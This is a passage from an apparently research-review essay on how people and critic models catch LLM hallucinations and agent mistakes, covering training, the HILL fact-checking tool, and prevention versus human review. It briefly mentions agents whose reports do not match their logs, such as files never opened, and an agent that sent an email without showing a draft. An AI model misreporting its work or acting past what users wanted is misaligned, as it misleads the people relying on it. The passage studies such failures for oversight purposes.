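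The closest evidence on training comes from two experiments described earlier. In one, flawed advice lowered the scores of physicians in Pakistan even though they had all taken a course on LLMs. That experiment had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the course helped. In the other, by Levy and colleagues, participants did not improve with practice, but they received no feedback, so the experiment is a poor test of training.

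Teaching people that LLMs make mistakes may only make them doubt every answer. The survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* included an example of a hallucination, which surprised some participants. One wrote that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT. They had learned that errors exist, but not how to recognise one. Among the users surveyed, 31% described a significant loss of trust after experiencing hallucinations, and 49% described no change.

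Practice with feedback could teach more, if someone knows the right answers. A course could show trainees an agent's report and then the log, and they might learn to look for files the agent never opened. The evidence here doesn't show whether this skill would last for months or carry over from file reviews to other tasks, such as online shopping. It would probably carry over least to judging motives, because a trainer who can't see an LLM agent's real reasons can't mark the trainee's answers.

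### A second model as critic

Developers can also have an LLM criticise the answer before the user reads it. Leiser and colleagues' tool, HILL, sends ChatGPT's answer back to ChatGPT with an instruction to act as an independent fact checker. HILL then highlights the statements criticised in the second reply and gives the reasons.

The researchers asked HILL 128 questions. It flagged 24 of the 38 wrong answers (63%) and 28 of the 90 right ones (31%), so more than half of the answers it flagged were right. It flagged many statements as subjective, often because they cited no source. HILL runs on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and a newer model may well do better.

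Whether people do better with a critic than the critic does alone depends on how well they judge its objections. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, that the critic performs like HILL, and that the user looks into every objection and judges 72.5% of them correctly, the figure from the U-Lens study:

| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 13 of 20 | 25 of 80 |
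| User who checks the critic's objections | 9 of 20 | 7 of 80 |

The user dismisses most of the critic's false objections but also some of its valid ones. Together, the user and the critic tell right answers from wrong ones better than the critic alone, but they catch fewer errors. The user also misses the seven wrong answers that the critic passed, unless they read the answers it didn't flag as carefully as the ones it did.

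Leiser and colleagues asked 17 people about their impressions of HILL, but did not measure whether users caught more errors with it. The participants were less wary of factual claims in HILL than in ordinary ChatGPT, and the researchers recognise that this could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error.

A critic that reads only an agent's report can be misled just as a human reader can. Confident closing phrases also misled the LLM judges in Advani's study. A critic could catch more errors by checking the agent's log or the receipts from its tools, which it can read faster than a person can.

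### Prevention or human review?

Zhang and colleagues would rather prevent hallucinations than rely on users to catch them. Leiser and colleagues don't expect error-free LLMs any time soon, and treat aids for readers as a complement to prevention. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* also cites theoretical work showing that no model can answer every possible question correctly. That result doesn't rule out a very low error rate, or a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know.

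The experiments suggest that preventing false statements works better than helping readers catch them. Suppose 10 of 100 explanations contain a hallucination and readers catch 30% of them, so seven get through. A warning that helped readers catch 50% would cut this to five, a bigger improvement than Nahar and colleagues' warning achieved. Halving the number of hallucinations would cut it to three or four, even if readers still caught only 30%, and wouldn't add false alarms.

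The stronger case for human review is that users rarely state everything they want. In the Magentic-UI study, the agent assumed that a family lived outside Washington state, which changed the price of their aquarium tickets. An agent could report that assumption truthfully and still give the family the wrong answer. The students whose agent sent an email without showing them a draft had a similar problem, because the agent did what they asked but not all of what they wanted. A fact-checker can't find such a mistake in the agent's report, because only the user knows the missing information.

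People who favour review are right that somebody has to check the agent's work against the user's wishes, but that doesn't mean the same person should also check every fact. Even a list of the agent's assumptions may not be enough. The redesigned Magentic-UI interface included one, and people caught no more wrong answers with it. It would probably work better if the agent asked about the few assumptions that affect the result before it starts. A parent can immediately say whether the family lives in Washington. Finding out whether the agent read the youth price or guessed it would mean going through its log, which software can do for them.
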